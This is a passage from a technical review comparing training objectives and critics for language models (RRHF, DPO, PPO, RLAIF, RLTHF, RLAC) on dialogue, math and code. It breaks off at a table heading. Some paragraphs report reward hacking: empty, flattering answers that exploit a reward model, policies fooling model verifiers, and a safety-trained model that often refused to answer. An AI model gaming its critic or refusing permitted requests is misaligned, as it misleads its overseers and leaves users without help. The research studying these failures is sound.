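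A likely reason is that a strong model's mistakes are harder to find. Zhang saw signs of this in a small exploratory test on MBPP programs written by two frontier models. Even the best-scoring judge did far worse on these models' wrong programs than on a weaker model's. Zhang notes that two models on one benchmark are limited evidence.

Outside mathematics and code, a judge often works from a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Gupta and Joshi describe a weak judge with a false-positive rate of 10.3% and a false-negative rate of 6.8% on medical rubrics, and rates of 19.8% and 4.4% on scientific ones. These rates were measured against the judgments of a panel of frontier models, so errors shared by the whole panel would go undetected. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, 18 judges had balanced accuracies (the average of their accuracies on met and unmet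 criteria) between 56% and 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What determines the direction of error

Gupta and Joshi claim that the direction of a critic's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, more than on the type of critic. The audits allow a rough test:

| Critic | What decides the verdict | Who made the check | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MBPP tests | About 3 inputs per problem | The benchmark's creators | Accepts wrong programs |
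| Extra MBPP tests | About 105 inputs per problem | An automatic generator | Rejects some right programs |
| SWE-bench Verified tests | Behaviour and details of one fix | The projects' developers | Both |
| Replacement tests for weak suites | Behaviour that the old tests missed | A language model | Mostly rejects right fixes |
| Rule-based mathematics checkers | The form of the final answer | Programmers | Mostly rejects right answers |
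| Model verifier on MATH-500 | A model's reading of the answer | Developers, through a prompt | Mostly accepts wrong answers |
| AceMath-7B-RM | A learned score | Developers, through training data | Mostly rejects right answers |

The negative half of the claim is well supported by the table. Test suites and models each make both kinds of error, so knowing whether a critic is an executor or a model judge is not enough to predict which way it errs. The direction seems to depend on what the critic checks. Checks on a few examples of behaviour accept wrong programs, and checks on the exact form of an answer reject correct answers.

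The evidence on whether it matters who wrote the check is weaker. The replacement tests are the clearest case, but a language model wrote them specifically to exclude fixes that had passed before, and a human engineer with the same instructions might also have made them too strict. The two sets of MBPP tests have different authors, but one is also 34 times larger than the other. None of these audits gave people and models the same specification and the same number of tests to write, which would be necessary to separate the effects.

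Two factors other than authorship could explain the direction of a critic's errors. The first is which answers are audited. OpenAI examined problems that a strong model had failed and found tests that were too strict, while Rajan searched the same benchmark for wrong fixes that pass and found tests that were too lenient. The second is the cut-off for critics that give a score, such as the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. A developer decides how high the score must be for an answer to count as correct, and lowering the cut-off tends to produce fewer false negatives and more false positives. The direction of these critics' errors therefore depends partly on the developer's choice of cut-off.

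## Experiments that change the objective and keep the critic

Researchers compare objectives by giving two training methods the same feedback and comparing the resulting models, because developers can't tell from a critic's error rates which objective to use with it. These comparisons are hard to control. PPO keeps sampling new answers, so switching to it from RRHF or DPO usually also changes which answers the critic judges. The starting model and the tuning effort often change too.

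The best-known comparisons are also old. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that the best success rates on HumanEval exceed 95%, and most of the scores below are far lower. HumanEval has 164 problems, each worth 0.6 percentage points, so a difference of two or three points means little by itself.

### RRHF and PPO under one reward model

Yuan and colleagues compared RRHF with PPO on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogue data. Both methods used the same existing reward model, which picked the answer that people had preferred in 68% of test comparisons. The same reward model also scored the results. With the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca as the starting point, the average rewards were:

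| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Alpaca without further training | −1.18 |
| PPO | −1.03 |
| RRHF, answers sampled with diverse beam search | −1.03 |
| RRHF, answers sampled as in PPO | −0.96 |
| Alpaca without further training, best of four answers | −0.97 |

One version of RRHF uses diverse beam search, which generates several answers and penalises them for resembling one another. When people compared this version's answers with PPO's, they preferred RRHF's 27 times and PPO's 25 times, with 48 ties.

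The two methods tied, but neither achieved much. Each raised the reward by 0.15, while picking the best of four answers from the untrained model raised it by 0.21. PPO may have been at a disadvantage, because Yuan and colleagues took its settings from a public library's configuration for a different model. The result is good evidence that RRHF matches PPO as a small team might run it with borrowed settings, but little evidence about how it compares with carefully tuned PPO.

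Xu and colleagues did tune PPO, and they got a very different result on the same dialogue data. They started from Llama-2-7B and scored the answers with a reward model they had not used in training. The fine-tuned starting model scored 0.532, RRHF 0.523, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718, so RRHF slightly lowered the model's score.

An ablation by Yuan and colleagues may explain RRHF's poor score. When they trained Alpaca with RRHF on only the two answers that came with the dataset, its reward fell well below its starting value, to −1.31. Training on only the model's own samples gave −1.08, and combining the two sources gave about −1.02. If Xu and colleagues gave RRHF only the dataset's answers, as they did with DPO, we would expect a poor score.

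The choice of training answers also mattered more than the choice of starting model. Yuan and colleagues trained three models on the dataset's answers, and all three ended at −1.31. In most runs, the trained model's average reward was close to that of the best training answer for each prompt. They conclude that RRHF teaches a model to produce in one attempt roughly what it could already produce by picking the best of several.

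### Does ranking add anything to imitation?

RRHF may mostly reproduce the best available answer, so Yuan and colleagues tested whether imitating that answer would work as well. When they removed the ranking loss from a version that used ordinary beam search, the reward dropped from −1.03 to −1.14. Alpaca without RRHF training scored −1.18, so imitation accounts for 0.04 of the improvement and the ranking loss for the other 0.11.

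Shen and colleagues trained PanGu-Coder2 by applying RRTF to StarCoder, an open code model with 15 billion parameters, on about 68,000 programming problems. The model's HumanEval score rose from 32.93% to 62.20%, a record for an open code model in July 2023. But both terms of the RRTF loss favour the teacher's program, and Shen and colleagues did not train a control model with the imitation term alone. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of ranking from the benefit of copying a stronger model.

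The closest substitute is WizardCoder, which other researchers made by fine-tuning the same StarCoder model on answers from OpenAI's models, without a ranking loss. It scored 59.80%, solving four fewer problems than PanGu-Coder2. The two models were trained on different data, and the amount of data had a large effect. PanGu-Coder2's best score was about 54% with 38,000 problems and 62% with 68,000. Shen and colleagues also compressed the finished model to 8-bit precision, which normally lowers accuracy slightly, but its score rose by four problems, to 64.63%. The lead over WizardCoder could therefore easily be due to chance.

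Results on other benchmarks were mixed. PanGu-Coder2 solved 72 of 300 LeetCode problems, compared with 58 for WizardCoder and 33 for StarCoder. On CoderEval's 230 functions from real projects, it solved 88, compared with 87 for the original StarCoder. Most of the HumanEval gain probably came from imitating stronger teachers, though the LeetCode result allows for some contribution from ranking.

Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They collected problems and tests from sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces, and had each of three code models write eight programs per problem. An executor ran the tests. For each problem they kept one program that passed and one that failed, which gave roughly 3,000 pairs. They then trained each model both with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which imitates the passing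 programs, and with DPO, which uses the pairs.

| Model | Benchmark | Start | Imitation | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | HumanEval | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.878 |
| | MBPP | 0.783 | 0.767 | 0.804 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | HumanEval | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.787 |
| | MBPP | 0.743 | 0.717 | 0.765 |
| CodeLlama-Instruct 7B | HumanEval | 0.390 | 0.360 | 0.427 |
| | MBPP | 0.548 | 0.556 | 0.571 |

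Each method has twelve scores, including those from the versions of both benchmarks with extra tests. DPO improved all twelve, while imitation lowered nine and raised one, although Miao and colleagues describe imitation as an improvement. CodeQwen's gain from DPO on HumanEval was eight problems, and most of the other gains were smaller, but their consistency is unlikely to be luck. A model that imitates its own correct programs is trained only on what it could already write, whereas DPO also uses the failed programs, which add information about what to avoid.

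Miao and colleagues present DPO as an alternative to PPO. They argue that rule-based rewards are too coarse, because a program with one syntax error gets the same penalty as one with many. On each of two example problems, DPO's implicit reward gives different scores to two wrong programs that such a rule would score the same. Two examples don't establish that the implicit reward usually ranks wrong programs correctly. The paper's evidence favours DPO over imitation, but it reports no PPO results, so the comparison with reinforcement learning remains open.

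### PPO and DPO on programming contests

Xu and colleagues made that comparison with an executor as the critic for both methods. They fine-tuned CodeLlama at three sizes on APPS, then trained it further with either PPO or iterative DPO. In PPO, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed all tests and 0 otherwise. In each round of iterative DPO, the model writes new programs, the tests label them, and the model is trained with DPO on the resulting pairs. The scores are the share of problems for which at least one of five programs was correct.

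| CodeLlama size | Difficulty | Fine-tuned start | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Introductory | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| | Competition | 2.8% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 13B | Introductory | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| | Competition | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| 34B | Introductory | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| | Competition | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Iterative DPO made every model worse. PPO improved the two larger models, more than doubling the largest one's score on competition problems, but did not help the smallest.

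On CodeContests the gap was larger. The model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and ten of those that did best on the public tests were then run on the hidden tests. The fine-tuned 34B model solved 15.2% of the test problems, compared with 22.4% after PPO and 3.2% after iterative DPO. Ordinary DPO, trained on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs, solved none, and after one pass through the data the model was producing meaningless snippets. This is consistent with a known weakness of the DPO loss, which can shift probability to text that nobody judged.

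Xu and colleagues conclude that PPO is the better method, but their own ablation makes that conclusion depend on a lot of tuning. With a batch size of 64 and none of their improvements, PPO took the 34B model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% down to 18.0%, much worse than iterative DPO. Three changes rescued it:

- Normalising the advantages, which keeps their scale steady from batch to batch, raised the score to 38.1%.
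- A larger batch raised it to 42.3%.
- Letting the reference model slowly follow the policy, instead of freezing it, raised it to 44.4%.

A team that had stopped at the first version would have reached the opposite conclusion. Tuning mattered far less for dialogue, where the same three changes raised PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718.

PPO also got more training than DPO. It ran for up to 16 passes through the problems, and Xu and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data. They gave DPO a single pass because more training made it worse. A simple tuning failure seems unlikely, since they tried several batch sizes for DPO and several values of β for both methods, and β made little difference to DPO.

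The pairs themselves may have been a bigger problem. Many of them paired a solution from the dataset with one of the model's failures. These differ in style as well as correctness, and DPO can lower its loss by learning to tell the styles apart. Miao and colleagues took both programs in each pair from the model itself, which may be why DPO helped in their experiment and hurt in this one. Their models had also already been extensively instruction-tuned, and their benchmarks were easier.

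### Answers from the model itself

Miao and colleagues swapped the training pairs of CodeQwen and DeepSeek-Coder to test whether it matters which model wrote the programs. CodeQwen gained five HumanEval problems from DeepSeek-Coder's programs, compared with eight from its own. DeepSeek-Coder gained one HumanEval problem from CodeQwen's programs, compared with three from its own, and fell below its starting score on the other three benchmarks.

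Miao and colleagues call the original pairs on-policy, although the models wrote them before training and the data stayed fixed as the policy changed. Exchanging the pairs also changed which problems each model trained on, because problems that a model always or never solves yield no pairs. A stronger model's pairs therefore come from harder problems, and DeepSeek-Coder may have suffered partly because CodeQwen's problems were too hard for it.

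Xu and colleagues compare ordinary DPO, iterative DPO and PPO on the same dialogue data, which gives a rough measure of how much new answers help. DPO had a reward score of 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, so several rounds of new answers closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. The gap also narrowed in human evaluations, where judges preferred PPO to DPO by 45% to 29%, but to iterative DPO by only 38% to 33%. In 100 comparisons between PPO and DPO, GPT-4 preferred PPO in 42 and DPO in 30, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in five.

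Not all of the improvement comes from the fresh answers. Ordinary DPO learned from human labels, but iterative DPO used a learned reward model to judge the new answers, and PPO also learned from a reward model. The step from DPO to iterative DPO therefore changed both the critic and the data. Only the step from iterative DPO to PPO comes close to isolating the training method.

A second dialogue dataset, SafeRLHF, has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues put safety first when they built the preference pairs. They measured helpfulness relative to Beaver, a model released alongside the dataset, so a negative number means the model being tested was less helpful than Beaver.

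| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca's data (start) | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that start | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the original start | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO after extra fine-tuning on safe answers | 99.6% | +4.47 |

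Extra fine-tuning on the dataset's own safe answers raised DPO's safety score by 16 points, and four rounds of fresh answers raised it by another 28. DPO then matched PPO on safety but was much less helpful. One possible reason is that PPO uses the size of each reward, which DPO discards, though the experiment does not isolate this effect.

Coverage affected both methods. When Xu and colleagues used only a subset of the Anthropic data that concerns helpfulness, DPO's score fell from 0.615 to 0.544 and PPO's from 0.718 to 0.602. PPO's score fell further, but DPO lost a larger share of its gain over the starting model's 0.532 (86%, compared with 62% for PPO).

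### The starting model

DPO's results depend heavily on the model it starts from. Xu and colleagues ran DPO and PPO on APPS from two versions of CodeLlama 13B. Starting from the version fine-tuned on APPS, DPO reached an average score of 12.8% and PPO 15.1%. Without that fine-tuning, PPO still reached 13.8%, but DPO reached only 0.24%. PPO can recover from a poor start because it keeps sampling and correcting the model's current outputs, whereas DPO trained on pairs of text that the model would rarely have produced.

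Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, examined the starting point more broadly, using five open models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model came in a base version (trained only to predict text) and an instruct version (fine-tuned to follow instructions). The models wrote their own tasks and programs. An executor sorted the programs into passing and failing, and each pair contained one of each. Each dataset had between 31,000 and 73,000 pairs. Every model first imitated the passing programs for two epochs. It was then trained with either DPO or BoNBoN, which combines imitation of the best of several samples with a loss that contrasts the best with the worst.

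Because Sivapiran and Uddin report scores after the imitation stage too, the effect of each stage is visible. These are the HumanEval results:

| Model | Version | Start | After imitation | Then DPO | Then BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Base | 72.0% | 72.6% | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| | Instruct | 85.4% | 86.0% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Base | 37.2% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 51.8% |
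| | Instruct | 61.0% | 57.9% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | Base | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| | Instruct | 39.0% | 40.9% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Base | 33.5% | 34.1% | 34.1% | 36.6% |
| | Instruct | 66.5% | 62.2% | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Base | 46.3% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 41.5% |
| | Instruct | 72.0% | 73.8% | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The paper's headline 42% functional improvement comes from its largest gain, 15.8 points for the base version of Llama-3. Imitation accounted for 9.8 of those points before DPO began, and the final model still scored below the original instruct version. On average, DPO raised scores by 1.8 points over imitation alone in base models and lowered them by 0.5 in instruct models.

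CodeLlama's base version solved 3% of HumanEval but 56% of MBPP, where it slightly outperformed its instruct version. This suggests a problem with the format of its answers. A relative change from 3% also means very little.

Other functional tests gave similar results. The five instruct models have 25 scores across HumanEval, MBPP, their extended versions and EvalPerf (a test of efficiency). DPO raised ten of them, lowered ten and left five unchanged. The paper's summaries report functional improvement in 51% of cases in one place and 15.8% in another, so its tables are a safer guide. The tables also need some care, because the base and instruct versions of Llama-3 have identical scores after BoNBoN on five of the seven categories of EvoEval, a harder set of coding problems. This looks like a copying error, and the reported 94% gain on difficult problems depends on those scores.

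Sivapiran and Uddin also trained the models for non-functional qualities such as readability, style and clear explanation, and GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the results out of 10. They conclude that these qualities improve more reliably than correctness and recommend that developers start with them. The results for Llama-3's instruct version support this, as its rating fell from 5.42 to 5.15 after imitation and then rose to 6.53 with DPO, so the preference stage produced the whole gain. But DPO changed the ratings of three of the other four instruct models by 0.03 or less, and the rating of CodeLlama's instruct version fell from 0.60 to 0.44. The headline gain of 75% is for CodeLlama's base version, which rose from 0.48 to 0.84, and imitation alone had taken it to 0.77.

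It is also unclear how the models learned about readability. The paper describes special prompts for qualities like readability but no special critic, so a passing program apparently still ranked above a failing one. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings were within three points of a human annotator's in 85% of cases, a loose standard on a ten-point scale.

Both studies of DPO for code include CodeLlama-Instruct 7B, with the same starting score of 39.0%. DPO raised the score to 42.7% in Miao and colleagues' experiment and lowered it to 37.2% in Sivapiran and Uddin's. Both used an executor and self-generated programs, so neither the loss nor the type of critic explains the difference of nine problems. Miao and colleagues applied DPO directly to a few thousand pairs on contest problems with existing tests. Sivapiran and Uddin used about 70,000 pairs, but the extra data did not make up for the disadvantages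 of using tasks that the model had invented and starting with two epochs of imitation. They list one dataset per model family, so the instruct version may also have learned from programs written by its weaker base version.

### Is online reinforcement learning worth the trouble?

Reward-free methods may well be enough. RRHF needs only one model in memory while it trains on answers collected beforehand. On eight A100 GPUs, Yuan and colleagues spent four to six hours on sampling and about as long on training, compared with about 30 hours for a version that sampled new answers during training. Training on a few thousand pairs improved all three models that Miao and colleagues tested. In dialogue, human judges rated iterative DPO close to a carefully tuned PPO. A developer with a good starting model who can run the critic again every few rounds may gain little from PPO.

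The evidence for online reinforcement learning comes mainly from hard problems and weak starting models. Iterative DPO made CodeLlama worse on APPS at every size, and on CodeContests it wiped out most of the model's ability. PPO improved the 34B model on both benchmarks and was much less sensitive to the starting point. These results come from one research group and one family of models, but the gaps are far too large to be noise.

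These results still don't show that PPO's loss is responsible for its lead on code. PPO training generated and tested new programs in up to 16 passes. It also made use of problems where every program in DPO's sample had failed, without needing solutions from another source. A fair test would start DPO, PPO and GRPO from the same checkpoint and allow each the same number of new programs, test runs and tuning attempts. My guess is that PPO's lead would shrink considerably under those conditions, since new answers closed most of the gap in dialogue, but iterative DPO failed on APPS, which is a reason for doubt.

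Online sampling also gives the policy more opportunity to exploit its critic. When Yuan and colleagues had RRHF sample from the current policy, the average reward rose from about −1 to 0.34, but the answers had become friendly and empty, with strings of thanks and offers of further help. Adding a KL penalty lowered the reward to −0.86, still better than PPO or ordinary RRHF, but the penalty required the reference model that RRHF was meant to make unnecessary.

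Xu and colleagues found a similar effect with PPO, in an appendix to a paper that reports PPO outperforming DPO in all its experiments. They removed every SafeRLHF pair in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe, so the remaining labels were only about safety. The model trained with PPO on this data gave safe answers 94.9% of the time, but its helpfulness score was −8.04 and it often refused to answer. The DPO model gave safe answers 95.8% of the time and had a helpfulness score of −2.86.

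## Experiments that change the critic and keep the objective

To compare two critics fairly, a researcher has both judge the same answers, trains the same starting model by the same method on each set of judgments, and has an independent evaluator score the results, since a model trained on one critic's judgments tends to score well with that critic. Few experiments meet all of these conditions.

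### Human and model labels in one pipeline

An early experiment at Google came close to changing only the critic. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human feedback with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model supplies the preferences. They took answer pairs that people had already labelled, either summaries of Reddit posts or replies from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogue data, and had the largest version of Google's model PaLM 2 label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2's labels, then used each to train the smallest PaLM 2 with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO. People ranked the final answers.

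| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback beats the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback beats the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback beats human feedback | 50% | 52% |

For harmless dialogue, people judged each answer separately. They found 64% of the starting model's answers harmless, compared with 76% after training on human feedback and 88% after training on AI feedback.

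Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model. When Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates at equal length, the rates fell from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%, so length accounts for more than half of each policy's lead over 50%. The two policies remained close, with the one trained on AI feedback winning 47% of direct comparisons.

The set-up favoured the AI labels in some ways. Lee and colleagues chose the AI labeller's prompt by how well the resulting labels agreed with several thousand human labels, so the method still depended on human feedback. A language model also helped to choose which checkpoint of each policy to evaluate. But each AI label cost about 6 cents at 2023 prices, compared with an estimated 67 cents for a human label.

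Combining human and AI labels did not help. A reward model trained on both produced a policy that beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. An AI label seems to add little to a pair that a person has already judged.

### What a weak labeller can teach

The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with human labels on 62.7% of summary pairs, while the largest agreed on 78.0%. When Lee and colleagues used the smallest model as the labeller, the resulting policy beat the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the largest model's labels. That difference could be due to chance. At equal summary length, both policies won 59% of the time.

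The labels were averaged probabilities rather than simple choices, which may explain why so many errors had so little effect. Lee and colleagues showed the labeller each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer. The small model favoured the same position in both orders for 56% of pairs, and the large one for 18%. Averaging gives these pairs labels near 50–50, from which the reward model learns little. If these labels are right half the time, the small model must have been right on about 79% of the other pairs to reach 62.7% overall, and the large model on about 84%. By this rough calculation, the two labellers differ in accuracy by only 5 points on the pairs that most affect the reward model's training.

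The small model did better still when it scored the policy's summaries directly, without a reward model. It rated each new summary from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. The policy beat the starting model 74% of the time (65% at equal length), and people preferred it to the version with a reward model in 60% of direct comparisons. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model loses information when it imitates the labeller, and that it becomes less accurate during training because it learned from answers that the policy no longer writes. Some of the gain may also come from the prompt, which changed from comparing answers to rating them.

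*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) notes that in open projects, the model that supplies the preferences is often stronger than the one that wrote the fine-tuning answers. AI feedback may therefore work by teaching the policy what better fine-tuning data would have taught it. This is a serious objection to many reported gains, but it does not apply to one of Lee and colleagues' runs. For helpful dialogue, they used the same checkpoint as the judge and the starting policy, and the trained policy still won 66% of comparisons with that checkpoint.

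### Correcting a model's labels by hand

If a model labels most pairs correctly, people could concentrate on the rest, but they first have to find them. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), short for Reinforcement Learning from Targeted Human Feedback, uses a reward model to do this. GPT-4o first labels every pair, then the reward model learns from these labels and scores the same pairs. A label fits the pattern of the others if the labelled winner scores much higher than the loser, and is suspect if the winner scores lower.

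The method automatically reverses the most suspect labels and sends slightly less suspect ones to people for relabeling. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels, which count several times over, and on the model labels that look reliable, leaving out many of the doubtful ones. The process repeats for several rounds.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues worked on a quarter of each dataset and drew the human labels from those that came with the data. They used 6% of all the human labels for dialogue and 7% for summaries, which amounts to about a quarter of the labels in the part they worked on. The last reward model then labelled the full dataset for DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, compared the resulting policies with the fine-tuned starting model:

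| Source of the labels | Dialogue, GPT-4o | Summaries, GPT-4o | Summaries, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 49.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| Model, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

With the same number of human labels, targeting which examples humans labelled beat choosing them at random by 2.5 to 5.6 points. With targeting, the quality of the first labeller also hardly mattered, since GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o led to similar final results.

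RLTHF's lead over purely human labels is harder to interpret. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues attribute it to removing noisy and biased labels, but RLTHF's labels all came from a reward model, which smooths out inconsistencies, whereas the human labels apparently went into DPO unchanged. Training a reward model on the human labels and relabelling the data with it might have produced some of the same benefit.

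Besides finding the errors, the method repeats the human labels and leaves out doubtful labels. In a separate test on the dialogue data, five rounds of the full method raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. When Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues removed those two steps, the same human effort raised it only to 75.8%, because the corrections were too few to outweigh the wrong labels that stayed in the data.

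The dialogue results also seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, since training on GPT-4o's labels did not improve the policy, while PaLM 2's labels worked as well as human ones. The two experiments used different objectives and evaluators, and Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues chose not to tune the labeller's prompt. A model's labels may need that tuning before they can replace human labels.

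### Choosing pairs without changing the critic

Active selection also tries to choose the pairs that are most useful to judge, but the critic stays the same. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it in online DPO, where the policy writes new answers throughout training. The method picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain, then the pairs of answers with the widest gap in implicit reward. The paper compared this method with random selection using four small policies and several judges, with three runs of each combination.

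Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. With GPT-5 as the judge, the policy trained on random pairs beat its starting model 54.7% of the time, and the policy trained on actively selected pairs did so 49.0% of the time. Active selection also took 20 times as long per cycle. Oh and colleagues suggest that answers from the current policy are already informative, so a random sample works well enough. They tested only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

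This does not contradict RLTHF, where selection corrected labels by determining which of a weak critic's verdicts a better critic would replace. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, selection changed only which questions the critic answered.

The study also compares judges. The change in average accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning is a better measure for this than the win rates, because each judge scored the policies it had trained. This change shows whether training damaged the model. The table gives it in percentage points for random selection, averaged over the three smallest policies.

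| Judge | Harmless dialogue | Helpful dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | −9.7 | +1.4 | +1.1 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | +0.6 | +0.1 | −9.8 |
| Beaver, a reward model for safety | −3.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.3 | Not tested | Not tested |

On harmless dialogue, the weak judge did the most damage, as expected. One policy reached a 98% win rate under DeBERTa while losing 5 points of accuracy. But on general instructions, the weak judge did no harm and the strong one did. The large losses mostly reflect a few runs that collapsed. Skywork's average loss of about 10 points for each policy, and the very wide spread around it, are what one failed run in three would produce. With so few runs, the reversal could be bad luck, but the results don't support the idea that a strong judge is always safer.

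Active pair selection prevented some of these failures and caused others. With DeBERTa as the judge, it cut the Gemma-2B policy's loss on harmless dialogue from 12.4 points to 0.4, but it turned the Llama-3.2-3B policy's gain of 1.1 points on general instructions into a loss of 9.4.

### Rules, models and hybrids in mathematics

The usual complaint about rule-based math checkers is that they reject correct answers written in unexpected forms. *TinyV* (2025) adds a small verifier model to reduce these false negatives, and reports faster training and better final results than with the baseline verifiers. Gupta and Joshi report that such a fix raises the final score by 2.6 points, from 51.82 to 54.46.

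So modest a gain fits the theory of *J*, in which false negatives alone slow learning but do not reverse it.

Replacing the rules with a model is riskier. Huang and colleagues found that model-based verifiers classify a fixed set of answers more accurately than rules do, but are easier to exploit in training. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, when training used a fine-tuned verifier that writes out its reasoning, the reward kept rising after around step 450 while the true score fell. Training with the rule-based checker did not break down this way, although the checker's false negatives limited the final result.

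Simple patterns in an answer fooled generative verifiers, which write an explanation before their verdict, in up to 77.9% of cases. Discriminative verifiers, which give the verdict directly, were robust both on fixed answers and in training. Huang and colleagues recommend rules alone where they have high precision and high recall, and rules combined with a verifier, preferably a discriminative one, elsewhere.

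The hybrid passes an answer to the model only if the rules reject it, so the model cannot overturn an acceptance. But the rules reject nearly every wrong answer, so the model still checks nearly all of them. A policy that has learned to write wrong answers that the model accepts would therefore get them past the hybrid too.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) proposes a reward anchored to a rule's verdict, with a model's score adding finer distinctions. Its examples show the usual trade-off between the two. A strict checker rejects a correct list of number pairs because each pair is in its own box, while OpenAI's model o3 gives credit for sets of solutions that are only partly right. Anchoring the reward to the rule limits what a policy can gain from answers the model overrates, but it also lets the rule's mistakes affect the reward more.

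### Tests and learned judges in code

For code, the cleanest experiment would label the same pool of programs with tests and with a model judge, train a policy on each set of labels using the same loss, and measure both correctness and readability. The nearest comparison is in *RLAC* (2025), which compares its own method with two versions of an earlier project, AceCoder. One version rewards programs for passing tests, and the other uses a reward model trained on about 300,000 preference pairs built from the same collection of problems. The scores are averages over nine coding benchmark results, for two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

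| Training | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| Learned reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Tests | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

Tests were a better critic than the reward model. The difference was clear for the base version, where the reward model lowered seven of the nine scores. *RLAC* attributes this to noisy and incomplete tests in the reward model's training data, and argues that the errors grew as the policy's programs drifted away from that data. This is plausible, although the other version trained on tests from the same source and improved.

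All nine scores come from running programs, so they cannot show whether the reward model taught anything that tests miss. For example, the reward model might have learned to score the readable program A above the dense program B, but these benchmarks would not detect that.

RLAC (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic) combines opinion with execution. A critic model reads a program and proposes one test that it expects the program to fail, and an external validator checks the result. If the program fails, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the policy 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. The reasoning starts from the fact that a program is correct only if it passes every possible test *c*, so its true reward is the lowest result over all tests. Nobody can run them all, and the critic's job is to find the worst one:

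$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y, c)\big]$$

where *R* is 1 if answer *y* to prompt *x* passes test *c*, and 0 if it fails. For program C, which mishandles lists of even length, a good critic would notice the missing case and propose the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The critic also learns from its results through DPO, so it can adapt as the policy changes. In ExecuCritic, by contrast, the learned critic ranks whole programs before any tests run.

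RLAC used 2,000 problems and 192,000 test runs, while AceCoder's test-based version used about 22,000 problems and 7.9 million runs. This reduction is more impressive than the gain in scores, which averages less than a point. RLAC also trained its policy with DPO and AceCoder did not, so the critic is not the only difference. The validator for code relies on a simulated solution, which can be wrong.

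The paper's experiment on short biographies is better controlled because every method used several rounds of DPO. Policies based on Qwen3-8B wrote eight sentences about a person, and an automatic checker compared the facts with Wikipedia.

| Critic | Share of facts correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.3% | None |
| ArmoRM, a general reward model | 72.3% | None |
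| Checker applied to every fact | 86.7% | 439,000 |
| RLAC: checker applied to facts that the critic doubts | 88.9% | 77,000 |

Both critics that used an outside source beat the one that didn't by more than 14 points. In a run with a smaller model, replacing the checker's verdicts with random ones left accuracy slightly below its starting value. The learned critic is therefore useful for deciding what to check, but the information about what is true comes from the checker.

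Freezing the critic barely changed the smaller model's factual accuracy, but the model learned to state fewer facts. With a frozen critic, 82.5% of its facts were correct and it gave 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 81.7% and 21.6 when the critic kept learning. On code, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. The final code scores differed by only 1.2 points, which is two problems on a set the size of HumanEval.

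### Does a more accurate critic yield a better policy?

Several of these experiments report both the critic's agreement with human labels and the quality of the policy trained on its verdicts. In the table, the first figure in each row is for the less accurate critic.

| Critics | Agreement with human labels | Result of training |
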